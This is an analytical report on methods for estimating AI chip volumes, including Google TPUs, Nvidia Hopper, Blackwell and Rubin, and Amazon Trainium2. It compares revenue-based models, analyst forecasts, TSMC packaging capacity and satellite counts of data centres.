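Google has said little about how many of each version it buys, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts. The assumed mix strongly affects the count. In fiscal 2024, about $7.25 billion would have bought 2.7 million chips if they were all v5es, or 1.2 million if they were all v5ps.

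The experts mainly advised that a TPU production line tends to switch from one chip to the next with little overlap. Nvidia, by contrast, makes two generations side by side for several quarters. The smaller TPUs for running models (v4, v5e, v6e) form one sequence, and the larger ones for training (v5p, v7) form another. Google also tends to announce a TPU after production has begun. It made meaningful numbers of v5es several months before offering a preview to cloud customers in August 2023, so dating production from the announcement would place the v5e's start too late.

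The mix of TPU versions is becoming harder to guess. Lin (2026) reports in *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months* that Google now plans to release new TPUs every six months. For each new version, analysts must estimate the price and when shipments shifted to it.

### The revision of January 2026

On 29 January 2026, when it corrected the bug in its Nvidia model, Epoch AI also revised its TPU model in response to expert feedback. The revision raised its estimate of total TPU computing power by 36 per cent, but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5 per cent.

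The estimated computing power rose because production shifts to better chips more quickly in the new model. The v6e becomes the dominant version by early 2025, and production of the v5e ends around the end of 2024. At the middle prices, $1 million buys 370 v5es, with the computing power of 74 H100s, or about 244 v6es, with the computing power of 227 H100s. Moving spending from the v5e to the v6e therefore triples the computing power but reduces the number of chips by a third.

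That change alone would have lowered the unit count, but Epoch AI also reduced its estimate of Broadcom's margin, which lowered the estimated price of each TPU and so raised the count. For the years after fiscal 2023, the margin range went from 50–70 per cent to 50–65 per cent. This moved the midpoint from 60 to 57.5 per cent, enough to add about 6 per cent to the count. The cut for fiscal 2023 was larger and would have added about 25 per cent to that year's much smaller total. Overall, the lower margin had a slightly larger effect on the unit count than the other change.

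The estimate of computing power can therefore change a lot while the unit count stays stable. The revision also shows how much the model depends on private advice, since no disclosure by Broadcom or Google had required it.

### Rival counts for 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to the following annual totals. The figures from GF Securities, a Chinese brokerage, appear in *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026).

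| Year | Epoch AI | Omdia | GF Securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.02 million | | |
| 2024 | 2.19 million | 1.5 million | 2.76 million |
| 2025 | 2.35 million to 2 November | | 2.85 million |

TechInsights' 2023 total of 3.85 million chips left out TPUs, and adding Epoch AI's count would raise it by about a quarter.

The highest figure for 2024 is nearly twice the lowest. Omdia's figure is probably too low, because Omdia seems to have credited some of Google's chips to Meta. GF Securities' figure looks too high for what Google spent. Dividing that spending, $7 billion to $7.5 billion, by GF Securities' 2.76 million chips gives an average of about $2,500 to $2,700 per chip. That is no more than the price of a v5e, but Google was also buying v5ps at more than twice that price. Broadcom's fiscal year ends two months before the calendar year, and correcting for this raises the average only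 to about $2,900. Epoch AI's figure fits the spending better, partly because Epoch AI calculated it from that spending.

Its own uncertainty is also wide enough to include both rivals. Adding up the low and high ends of its ranges for each version and quarter of 2024 gives 1.4 million to 3.1 million TPUs. (This exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, because some of the errors would cancel out.)

The figures for 2025 are much closer. If deliveries continued at October's pace to the end of the year, Epoch AI's total would be about 2.9 million, almost the same as GF Securities'. But GF Securities puts unit growth in 2025 at only 3 per cent, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 30 per cent.

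Google has never disclosed a chip count that could test any of these estimates. The closest it has come was in October 2025, when it confirmed a deal with Anthropic that SemiAnalysis had described as demand for at least 1 million TPUs. That deal committed future supply to one customer, so it doesn't show how many chips Google had received. According to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026), Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, told investors in September 2026 that Google's TPU sales business was twice the size of its nearest cloud rival's. The size of both businesses is undisclosed, so this ratio doesn't give a number of chips either.

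Without a disclosed TPU total, no one can tell whether the TPU model is less accurate than the Nvidia model, whose Blackwell estimate was 15 per cent too low.

### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

Forecasts of TPU volumes rose sharply after Google began seeking outside customers. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* reports that production forecasts for 2026 had doubled from about 2 million to about 4 million. GF Securities expects shipments of 4.5 million in 2026 and 8.84 million in 2027. In July 2026, TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* reported an even larger production target.

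Banks have also forecast Google's TPU sales to other companies, but in dollars or gigawatts. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* includes Morgan Stanley's forecast, and EconoTimes' *Evercore Sees Google TPU Sales Reaching $113 Billion in 2028* (2026) includes Evercore's.

| Forecast | Published | What it measures | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
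|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peddie | After October 2025 | Production | About 4 million | 5 million | 7 million |
| TechSpot | July 2026 | Planned production | | | Up to 15 million |
| GF Securities | August 2026 | Shipments | 4.5 million | 8.84 million | |
| Morgan Stanley | August 2026 | Sales to outsiders | 0.3 gigawatts (second half) | 3.2 gigawatts | 4.2 gigawatts |
| Evercore | October 2026 | Sales to outsiders | | $75 billion | $113 billion |

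None of the forecasts counts chips in use. Production comes before shipment, so in a fast-growing year a production forecast should be higher than a shipment forecast for the same chips. For 2027, however, the production forecast is 5 million and the shipment forecast is 8.84 million, so the difference must come from the forecasters' expectations. GF Securities made its forecast later, when demand looked stronger.

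Rallies' *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units* gives an even higher forecast, with shipments rising from about 4.3 million in 2026 to over 35 million by 2028. If the 35 million is an annual figure, the chips would cost about $420 billion at Ironwood's price. That is nearly five times Broadcom's AI revenue from all customers, which it forecast at $21.7 billion for its latest quarter, or about $87 billion a year.

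Broadcom's recent shipments offer an early check on the 2026 forecasts. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, about 65 per cent more than in the second. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) say in *The Epoch Brief* that these are fiscal quarters. Together, the two run from about February to 2 August and total nearly 1.3 million chips. To ship 4.5 million in 12 months, Broadcom would need to average 1.6 million in each of the next two quarters, twice its third-quarter level.

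Broadcom expects its AI revenue to grow by 30 per cent in the fourth quarter. If TPU shipments grow at that rate for two quarters, the 12-month total will be about 3.7 million, which is close to the 4 million Peddie reports and nearly a fifth below GF Securities' forecast. Any TPUs Google gets from another supplier would add to this total.

### TPUs sold to other companies

Duprey notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, began to record revenue from TPU systems delivered to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all become TPU customers by November. Google's purchases therefore no longer equal total TPU production, and analysts now need to know what share of Broadcom's revenue comes from TPUs, whoever buys them.

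That share is becoming harder to estimate. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Tan told analysts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs for Google and Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were all increasing. HSBC's 78 per cent for Google may or may not include TPUs that go to Anthropic. Misidentifying a customer can also distort the count. In 2025 Counterpoint Research attributed an order of around $10 billion to OpenAI, which was designing its own chip with Broadcom, but the buyer was Anthropic, which was ordering TPUs. An estimate that excluded the order as OpenAI's would have missed hundreds of thousands of TPUs.

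Prices have become less comparable too. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast after a potential order for 1 million TPUs at about $35 billion, according to 金融界's *AI推理时代，TPU需求炸裂式扩张!* (2026). The price works out to about $35,000 per TPU, almost three times what Google pays Broadcom for an Ironwood, because the buyer gets a complete system and Google adds its own profit. At the 30 per cent gross margin that Morgan Stanley assumes, each TPU in a system costs Google about $24,500, and the chip itself may be half of that. Dividing Google's system sales by the chip price would therefore nearly triple the count. Epoch AI plans to change its TPU prices to an average across all customers.

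Forecasts in gigawatts are even harder to convert into chip counts. Morgan Stanley assumes sales of $27 billion per gigawatt, or about 770,000 TPUs at $35,000 each. Peddie equates Anthropic's million TPUs with slightly more than one gigawatt. Epoch AI lists Ironwood's maximum power as 960 watts and estimates that a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips, which gives 520,000 TPUs per gigawatt. The 3.2 gigawatts that Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell in 2027 could therefore be anywhere from 1.7 million to 3.2 million chips, and newer versions will use different amounts of power.

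The same TPU can also appear in several companies' figures. If Google buys a chip from Broadcom and sells it to Oracle, which rents it to an AI laboratory, each company may report it as revenue or spending. *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing includes $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom and $114.5 billion of commitments to Google Cloud. The filing doesn't specify how much of the Google Cloud sum is for TPUs. Converting these commitments into chips and adding them to an estimate based on Broadcom's revenue would count many TPUs twice.

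Ownership will need a separate estimate. Epoch AI has so far assigned every TPU to Google, which helps make Google the largest owner of AI computing power in its ranking for the end of 2025. Chips that Anthropic or Oracle installs in other companies' data centres should no longer count towards Google's total. Some chips may also be installed late. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Tan told analysts Broadcom could ship significantly more chips but wondered whether customers would deploy them on time.

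Additional suppliers would create the opposite problem, an undercount, because Broadcom's revenue excludes any TPU that Google develops with another company. If Google moved a third of its orders to a second supplier while total TPU production stayed the same, a model based on Broadcom alone would show production falling by a third. An analyst would then also need the second supplier's TPU revenue and margin, or a different kind of evidence, such as the packaging capacity TSMC sets aside for all TPUs.

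## Estimates and forecasts from the supply chain

Nvidia and Broadcom report revenue only after a quarter has ended, and investors want chip volumes sooner. Bank analysts and research firms such as SemiAnalysis therefore study the Asian factories that make and assemble the chips. They focus mostly on CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process, because nearly all leading accelerators need it and it has often been in short supply.

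Dies were easier to get than CoWoS packaging. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Capacity Constraints*, reported that weak demand for PCs and phones had left TSMC with spare capacity for making dies, but AI chips had already used up the spare CoWoS capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Reportedly Triple Output of Compute GPUs in 2024* calculated that 2 million H100s would take nearly 31,000 wafers, about a fifth of TSMC's monthly capacity for the H100's class of process.

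### From packaging wafers to chips

The calculation has four inputs:

N = W × s × k × y

W is the number of CoWoS wafers processed in a year, s is one customer's share of them, k is the number of packages that fit on a wafer, and y is the yield, the fraction of packages that work.

In July 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast demand for 1 million CoWoS wafers in 2026, of which Nvidia would need about 595,000, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). TSMC would process 510,000 of Nvidia's wafers, and Nvidia could ship 5.4 million chips. That is 10.6 working packages per TSMC wafer, which would fit, for example, 11 packages per wafer and a yield of 96 per cent:

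510,000 × 11 × 0.96 ≈ 5.4 million

If only 10 packages fitted on each wafer, the same capacity would produce about 490,000 fewer chips.

TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists industry estimates of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's model assumes that capacity rises steadily between these dates, for a total of about 640,000 wafers in 2025. Multiplying the model's year-end rate of 66,000 by 12 would give about 790,000, which overstates that total by nearly a quarter.

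### Forecasts for the H100

In July 2023, Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia would increase shipments to more than 400,000 H100s per quarter. The next month, according to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was aiming for 1.5 million to 2 million H100s in 2024, up from about 500,000 in 2023.

Nvidia has not disclosed H100 shipments for any quarter or year, so these forecasts have to be tested against its revenue. In the quarter to January 2024, its compute revenue was about $15.1 billion. If 80 per cent of that came from H100s sold at Epoch AI's middle price of $30,700, Nvidia sold about 390,000 of them. It had therefore roughly reached SemiAnalysis's figure by the end of 2023, and it sold many more per quarter in 2024.

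For the fiscal year to January 2025, subtracting software, Blackwell and the H20 from Nvidia's compute revenue leaves about $76 billion for the H100 and H200. At $25,000 to $32,000 each, that would be 2.4 million to 3 million chips. Huang's total of 4 million Hopper chips outside China fits the lower half of this range better, because Nvidia also sold about 1 million in 2023 and several hundred thousand in 2025.

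The target reported in the Financial Times was therefore too low for the H100 and H200 combined. But Nvidia only began selling the H200 in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that it sold 680,000 in the last quarter of that year alone. H100 sales were probably between 1.5 million and 2 million, in line with the target.

### The 1.5 million H100s of late 2024

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, stating that some analysts estimate Nvidia produced up to 1.5 million H100s in the fourth quarter of 2024. Its source is a TweakTown article about a Morgan Stanley research note. According to Newsquawk's summary of 8 October 2024, *Morgan Stanley constructive on Nvidia (NVDA)*, the bank expected "Hopper volume (including H200 and H20)" of around 1.5 million. The figure was thus a forecast for the whole Hopper generation, made at the start of the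 quarter, and not a count of H100s produced.

Morgan Stanley's figure was probably too high even for all Hopper chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 680,000 H200s and 350,000 H20s that quarter, and that H200s were more than half of the units. That puts total Hopper sales between about 1.03 million and 1.36 million. Morgan Stanley was tracking production, so some of the difference may be chips that Nvidia had made but not yet sold.

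Partly because of this figure, Pilz and colleagues assumed that Nvidia made an average of 1 million H100s per quarter in 2024, which brought their high estimate for 2023 and 2024 to 4.5 million. Huang's total for the whole generation outside China was 4 million, even though it covered ten more months. Their low estimate of 2.5 million adds 500,000 for 2023 and 2 million for 2024. These numbers match the August 2023 forecasts, but Pilz and colleagues treated them as actual shipments.

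The revenue calculation above suggests about 3.5 million H100s and H200s over the two years, which is within their range, so their finding that their dataset covers 20 to 37 per cent of these chips is still reasonable. Their projection of AI chip production in 2030 is less reasonable because its high case treats 4.5 million chips, their total for two years, as one year's production and doubles it annually to reach 144 million. Starting from the 4 million they assumed for 2024 would give 128 million.

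### Blackwell's first two quarters

In September 2024 Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to ship 450,000 Blackwell chips in the last quarter of the year, for about $10 billion, according to Wccftech's *One Wall Street Titan Thinks NVIDIA Blackwell GPU Production Volume Will Hit*. That is about $22,000 per chip, well below the $30,000 to $40,000 that Huang had announced. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expected to produce 450,000 Blackwell AI GPUs in Q4* noted that Nvidia could earn $10 billion from fewer chips if it sold them in racks.

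By 8 October, after checks with companies that test the chips, Morgan Stanley had lowered its forecast to 250,000 to 300,000. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, expected fewer still, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Ship 150K-200K Blackwell GB200 AI Servers Q4 2024*. (Despite the headline, Kuo's figures are for chips.)

The last row of the table is Nvidia's Blackwell revenue, spread evenly over the months of each fiscal quarter and divided by a price of $33,000 to $42,000.

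| Source | October–December 2024 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, September | 450,000 | |
| Morgan Stanley, October | 250,000–300,000 | 750,000–800,000 |
| Kuo | 150,000–200,000 | 500,000–550,000 |
| Implied by Nvidia's revenue | 175,000–220,000 | 460,000–580,000 |

Kuo's forecast fits the revenue best. However, Morgan Stanley was counting chips at the testing stage, and Nvidia sells them some time later. If the delay is a month, the bank's figures should be compared with Nvidia's fiscal quarters, which start a month after calendar quarters. Revenue implies sales of 260,000 to 330,000 Blackwells in the first of these quarters and 550,000 to 700,000 in the second. By this comparison, Morgan Stanley's October forecast was accurate for the first but still too high for the second. Output was roughly tripling each quarter, so counting chips a month earlier or later is enough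 to change which forecaster was right.

Forecasts for the whole of 2025 varied more. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sees CoWoS Order Surge* (2025) cited a February report in Taiwan's Economic Daily News that shipments would pass 2 million. TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025* reported a forecast of 5.2 million from the bank JPMorgan. Subtracting 2024 sales from Huang's count of 3 million packages by the end of October, then adding an estimate for November and December based on Nvidia's revenue, gives roughly 3.5 million to 3.8 million. JPMorgan's forecast was therefore about 40 to 50 per cent too high if it was for packages. If it was for dies, it was equivalent to 2.6 million packages, about 30 per cent too low.

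### Blackwell racks

Analysts also forecast how many NVL72 racks, with 72 Blackwell packages each, server makers would ship in 2025. During 2024 the most optimistic forecasts were 50,000 to 80,000. In January 2025 Kuo predicted 25,000 to 35,000, according to 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site. Kuo said the date for volume shipments had slipped repeatedly, from September 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, because the rack combined many new technologies and its developers had too little time.

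Three weeks later Morgan Stanley cut its forecast for a different reason. It cited slower growth in Microsoft's capital spending and the company's comments about more efficient models, according to a post on SemiWiki, a semiconductor news site and forum.

| Date | Forecaster | Racks in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Morgan Stanley | 60,000–70,000 a year, including half-size racks |
| 13 January 2025 | Kuo | 25,000–35,000 |
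| Before February 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 30,000–35,000 |
| February 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 20,000–25,000 |
| November 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 28,000 |
| December 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 27,300 |

The July 2024 forecast comes from Longport, a brokerage's news service. The February cut comes from GuruFocus' *NVIDIA (NVDA) Faces GB200 Shipment Downgrade Amid Cloud Computing Cycle Concerns* (2025), and the last two figures come from Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics* (2025).

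No company has disclosed the number of racks, so the forecasts can only be checked against other estimates. Omdia later estimated 28,000, close to Morgan Stanley's final figure. If these figures are right, the most optimistic forecasts of 2024 were about two to three times too high, Kuo's range was correct, and Morgan Stanley cut its forecast too much in February. Saleem's *Here Is What Wall Street Analysts Are Forecasting About NVIDIA’s GB200* reports that HSBC lowered its forecast from 35,000 to 30,000, which brought it closer to Omdia's count.

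Most of the racks shipped late in the year. Morgan Stanley's *Why did GB200 NVL72 rack shipments fall in July?* (2025) estimated that the three main assemblers shipped about 2,000 in July, down from 2,500 in June. The bank estimated 5,500 for November, a fifth of the year's total. Multiplying the July estimate by 12 gives fewer than 25,000, which is below that total.

Rack forecasts were also a poor guide to chip sales. The 20,000 to 25,000 racks that Morgan Stanley expected in February would hold 1.4 million to 1.8 million packages, but Nvidia had shipped 3 million by October. Kuo had warned that the problem was supply rather than demand, so Nvidia was unlikely to cut its chip orders. But Kuo was too pessimistic about the next rack, the GB300, expecting it to ship in volume only in the first half of 2026. According to Epoch AI, the B300 chips inside it already made up two-thirds of Blackwell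 sales in the quarter to October 2025.

### Rubin in 2026

In late November 2026, the Japanese bank Nomura cut its 2026 forecast for Rubin chips from 2.02 million to 1.63 million, as reported in EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). Nomura blamed poor yields of HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory, limited packaging capacity at TSMC, and the difficulty of cooling denser systems. It moved some expected rack deliveries into early 2027 and raised its 2027 rack forecast from 66,000 to 75,000, mainly because SpaceX plans to add computing capacity.

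Earlier forecasts were higher. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast 5.4 million Nvidia chips for 2026, including 2.4 million Rubins, and JPMorgan forecast 5.7 million, or 2.85 million packages if it was counting dies. TrendForce also lowered Rubin's expected share of Nvidia's high-end shipments in 2026 from 29 to 22 per cent, according to I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments*.

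Suppliers had been more confident. In June 2026 they dismissed doubts about Rubin and predicted growth from the third quarter, according to *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (Lee, 2026). They know their own orders well, but they have an interest in sounding optimistic, and one missing component can delay a whole rack.

Even Nomura's reduced forecast of 1.63 million Rubin packages looks too high if it refers to chips that Nvidia sells in 2026. Nvidia's revenue suggests that it sold 240,000 to 480,000 in the quarter to October, the first in which it sold Rubin. To meet the forecast, it would have to sell at least 1.15 million more by the end of December. At $42,000 each, the lowest price that fits Nvidia's Rubin revenue so far, these would bring in $48 billion, nearly 60 per cent of the data-centre revenue that Nvidia's forecast implies for those weeks. Rubin's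 share in the quarter to October was 19 per cent. Nomura may be counting chips at an earlier stage, such as when they leave TSMC.

Morgan Stanley's total for 2026 has been more accurate than its Rubin figure because the bank overestimated Rubin and underestimated Blackwell, and the errors partly cancel out. It expected about 3 million chips from older generations, but Nvidia probably sold at least 4.7 million of them in the four quarters to October.

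### Amazon's Trainium2

The most successful of these forecasts was for Amazon's Trainium2 chip. According to Epoch AI, Morgan Stanley used CoWoS allocations to forecast in February 2025 that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. A year later, Amazon put its total so far at over 1.4 million.

Comparing the two requires adding the chips made in 2024 to the forecast. Epoch AI's estimate of about 300,000 is unsuitable because it is a fifth of Amazon's total, so using it would make the forecast fit almost automatically. SemiAnalysis's estimate that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024 is a better basis. With Morgan Stanley's 1.1 million for 2025, that ratio gives 275,000 chips for 2024 and 1.375 million for both years, within 2 per cent of 1.4 million.

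The true error was probably somewhat larger, because TSMC packages chips well before they reach a data centre. If chips take two months to get from packaging to a data centre, those Amazon had received by early February 2026 had entered packaging by early December. Another month's production, around 110,000 chips, would bring the total at the end of 2025 to about 1.5 million, making Morgan Stanley's forecast about 9 per cent too low. The forecast was still much closer than Epoch AI's first estimate, which relied on known data centres and was 1.8 times Amazon's figure.

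Trainium2 was easier to forecast than Blackwell or Rubin because it was already in production and its output was growing steadily. Morgan Stanley also forecast 180,000 Trainium3s for 2025, but Amazon has not disclosed a number for that chip.

However, the bank's conversion from wafers to chips is hard to follow. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* reports that Morgan Stanley assigned 30,000 wafers to Trainium2 and 16,000 to Trainium3 that month. If both sets of numbers come from the same model, each wafer would yield 37 Trainium2s but 11 Trainium3s. Tom's Hardware seems to treat these as wafers of compute dies, whereas Epoch AI describes the chip forecasts as based on packaging. Confusing the two types of wafer would cause a large error, since a wafer of compute dies can supply up to 65 H100s.

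### Secret allocations, double orders and unsold chips

TSMC and its customers keep their CoWoS allocations secret, and estimates of them differ widely. For 2025, TrendForce cited reports that Nvidia had ordered about 340,000 wafers, while Morgan Stanley estimated Nvidia's use at 535,000, though the two figures may cover different types of wafer. Allocations also change during the year. A Morgan Stanley report covered by Wccftech said that AMD and Broadcom had given up capacity for CoWoS-S, the older form of the process, and that Nvidia could have it converted to CoWoS-L, the form Blackwell uses. An analyst who still assigned that capacity to AMD and Broadcom would have counted too many of their chips and too few of Nvidia's.

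Orders can also overstate demand, because customers that expect a shortage may reserve more capacity than they need. In March 2025, TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Capacity Will Continuously Adjust to Meet Actual Demand* attributed a change in TSMC's capacity plans to earlier overbooking. Weeks before, the Economic Daily News had reported a surge in CoWoS orders and contradicted rumours of cuts by Nvidia.

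Some packaged chips don't work. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Details What Caused NVIDIA Blackwell Hiccup* reports that, according to Morgan Stanley, Nvidia discovered an early fault in Blackwell only after packaging, and scrapping the faulty units wasted scarce CoWoS capacity and memory. A forecast that assumed the yield of a mature product would have been too high.

Other chips work but stay unsold. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes the dies about ten weeks before a chip is sold and that packaging begins about eight weeks before. The gap can be much longer. New export rules in April 2025 left Nvidia with an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, and Reuters reported that it had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of the year. A count of packages made includes all these chips, at least 1.3 million, but a count of sales leaves them out until Nvidia sells them. Dies can also wait before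 packaging. In 2023 Nvidia ordered large numbers of H100 dies early and left them at TSMC until there was capacity to package them, according to Patel and colleagues.

Analysts often rely on the same information, so agreement between their figures is weaker evidence than agreement between separate investigations. Tom's Hardware took Morgan Stanley's wafer figures from an account on X. A SemiWiki post repeated a Taiwanese media report that Morgan Stanley had forecast CoWoS capacity would reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2025. Epoch AI uses SemiWiki as a source for its capacity estimates and also compares its results with SemiWiki's figures for AMD and Google.

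Capacity forecasts can be wrong. The forecast of 80,000 wafers a month was above the 65,000 to 75,000 that Epoch AI later used for the end of 2025. For the end of 2026, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast from 100,000 wafers a month to at least 120,000 to 130,000 in a single revision, according to Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025). All else equal, that would increase the number of chips by 20 to 30 per cent.

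### Epoch AI's component dataset

Epoch AI's component dataset estimates how much of the world's CoWoS capacity, high-bandwidth memory and advanced silicon four chip designers used in 2024 and 2025. It may look like a separate check on Epoch AI's chip sales figures, but it starts from those same figures and runs the packaging calculation backwards:

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × yield)

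If Epoch AI overestimates Nvidia's chip sales by 10 per cent, its estimate of the wafers used to make the chips also rises by 10 per cent. The dataset therefore can't independently confirm the number of chips.

It can show that a count is impossibly high, because the chips would need more components than suppliers made. Epoch AI estimates supply separately, from reports of TSMC's capacity and the revenue of memory makers. In its results, the four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used 98 to 99 per cent of CoWoS capacity in the winter of 2024–25, so much higher sales at that time would be hard to explain. The limit is less strict for 2025 as a whole, when they used about 87 per cent. (Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* puts it at over 90 per cent.)

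A count that is too low is harder to detect. Epoch AI's original model was 15 per cent below Huang's Blackwell total, and matching his figure would require 18 per cent more packages. Nvidia had 58.5 per cent of CoWoS capacity in 2025, and 13 per cent was not assigned to any of the four designers, so Nvidia could have used 22 per cent more without exceeding supply. The component estimates would therefore not have revealed the error.

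The dataset adds some new evidence about production. Nvidia reported $21.4 billion of inventory at the end of January 2026, including $8.8 billion of finished goods and $8.8 billion of unfinished goods. Epoch AI estimates the value of the data-centre GPUs in that inventory and divides it by the cost of making each chip. This gives a rough number of chips that Nvidia had made or started but not sold, which cannot be worked out from revenue alone.

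Other analysts' figures lend some support to Epoch AI's estimates but do not confirm them. For 2024, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers, and JPMorgan estimates 192,000. JPMorgan has not published its method, however, and may, like Epoch AI, have worked backwards from Nvidia's revenue. The two differ more on Google's chips in 2025, for which Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers and JPMorgan 96,000, though JPMorgan's figure is for Broadcom and may include chips for Meta.

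## Counting chips in known data centres

Researchers can also estimate chip numbers from the data centres that house the chips. Large AI data centres are visible from space, and their power supply limits how many chips they can run. Researchers can estimate how many chips each known site has and add these up. To get a company's total, or the world's, they must then estimate the number elsewhere.

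### From satellite images to chips

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. It recognises AI data centres by the cooling equipment outside the buildings, the rows of backup generators and the electrical substation nearby. A series of satellite images gives approximate dates for land clearing, roofing and completion. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit documents often list the number and size of the generators, which roughly indicate how much power the site can use.

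Cooling equipment has to remove the heat that the computers produce, so its capacity indicates their maximum power, called IT power. Epoch AI estimates this capacity from features such as the number and size of the fans. It then calculates the number of chips:

N = P ÷ (c × o)

P is the site's IT power, c is the maximum power of one chip, and o is an overhead factor for the rest of the server and other computing equipment. For most chips other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI sets o at 1.74.

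CoreWeave's disclosures are a good test of this conversion. The company added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Epoch AI notes that the method predicts 1,454 watts, about 1 per cent less.

Chips are harder to count at most sites because the owner discloses neither the power nor the chips. Epoch AI infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying about a quarter earlier. It expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

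SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it to companies instead of publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Outsiders can therefore check Epoch AI's site estimates much more easily than SemiAnalysis's.

### Amazon's Trainium2 sites

Epoch AI's first estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips relied on two large sites, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison County, Mississippi. Both are probably part of Project Rainier, Anthropic's cluster. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling units, so the cooling model does not work for them. Epoch AI's figures for both sites come to about 57 megawatts and 65,000 Trainium2s per building, so its estimate is in effect a count of finished buildings.

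Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists seven buildings in operation by June 2025 and 11 by late December. It estimates when each building began operating from the state of its roof and generators, and counted the four newest as operational in December because their roofs had been complete for over seven months and their generators looked finished. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* lists five buildings in operation since June 2025. These building counts gave about 714,000 chips at the Indiana site and 320,000 at the Mississippi site at the end of 2025, or 1.034 million in total.

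To estimate all of Amazon's Trainium2s, Epoch AI divided this number by two shares:

Total = (714,000 + 320,000) ÷ (a × b)

The first share, a, is the proportion of Anthropic's Trainium2s that were at the two sites, which Epoch AI put at 70 to 85 per cent. The upper limit is based on SemiAnalysis's estimate that Anthropic's capacity in early 2025, most of which predated the sites' opening, was about 15 per cent of its capacity at the end of the year. The second share, b, is the proportion of all Trainium2s that Anthropic used. Epoch AI put this at 60 to 90 per cent and called it a "rough guess".

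With the middle of each range, the calculation is:

1.034 million ÷ (0.775 × 0.75) ≈ 1.78 million

The published model gives 1.9 million, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. This is higher than 1.78 million, probably because the model samples its inputs at random and the ranges for the two sites extend further up than down.

Epoch AI's first published point estimate, in early January 2026, was higher still, at 2.5 million. In February Amazon put the number at over 1.4 million. On 23 March Epoch AI replaced its estimate with Amazon's figure, according to its *Changelog*. The difference of 1.1 million chips was equivalent to about 720,000 H100s, or nearly 5 per cent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had given as a worldwide minimum.

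### Where the error came from

Most of the error probably came from the two shares. The table uses the same site count for all three totals, although the January estimate may have used a slightly different one.

| Source of the total | At the two sites | Elsewhere | Total | Share at the two sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's first estimate | 1.03 million | 1.47 million | 2.5 million | 41% |
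| Epoch AI's published model | 1.03 million | 0.87 million | 1.9 million | 54% |
| Amazon | 1.03 million | 0.37 million | 1.4 million | 74% |

If the site count is right, the first estimate put four times too many chips elsewhere. A share of 41 per cent requires values near the bottom of both of Epoch AI's ranges, since 70 per cent of 60 per cent is 42 per cent. Amazon's total requires values near the top of both. For example, if 85 per cent of Anthropic's chips were at the two sites, Anthropic must have used 87 per cent of all Trainium2s.

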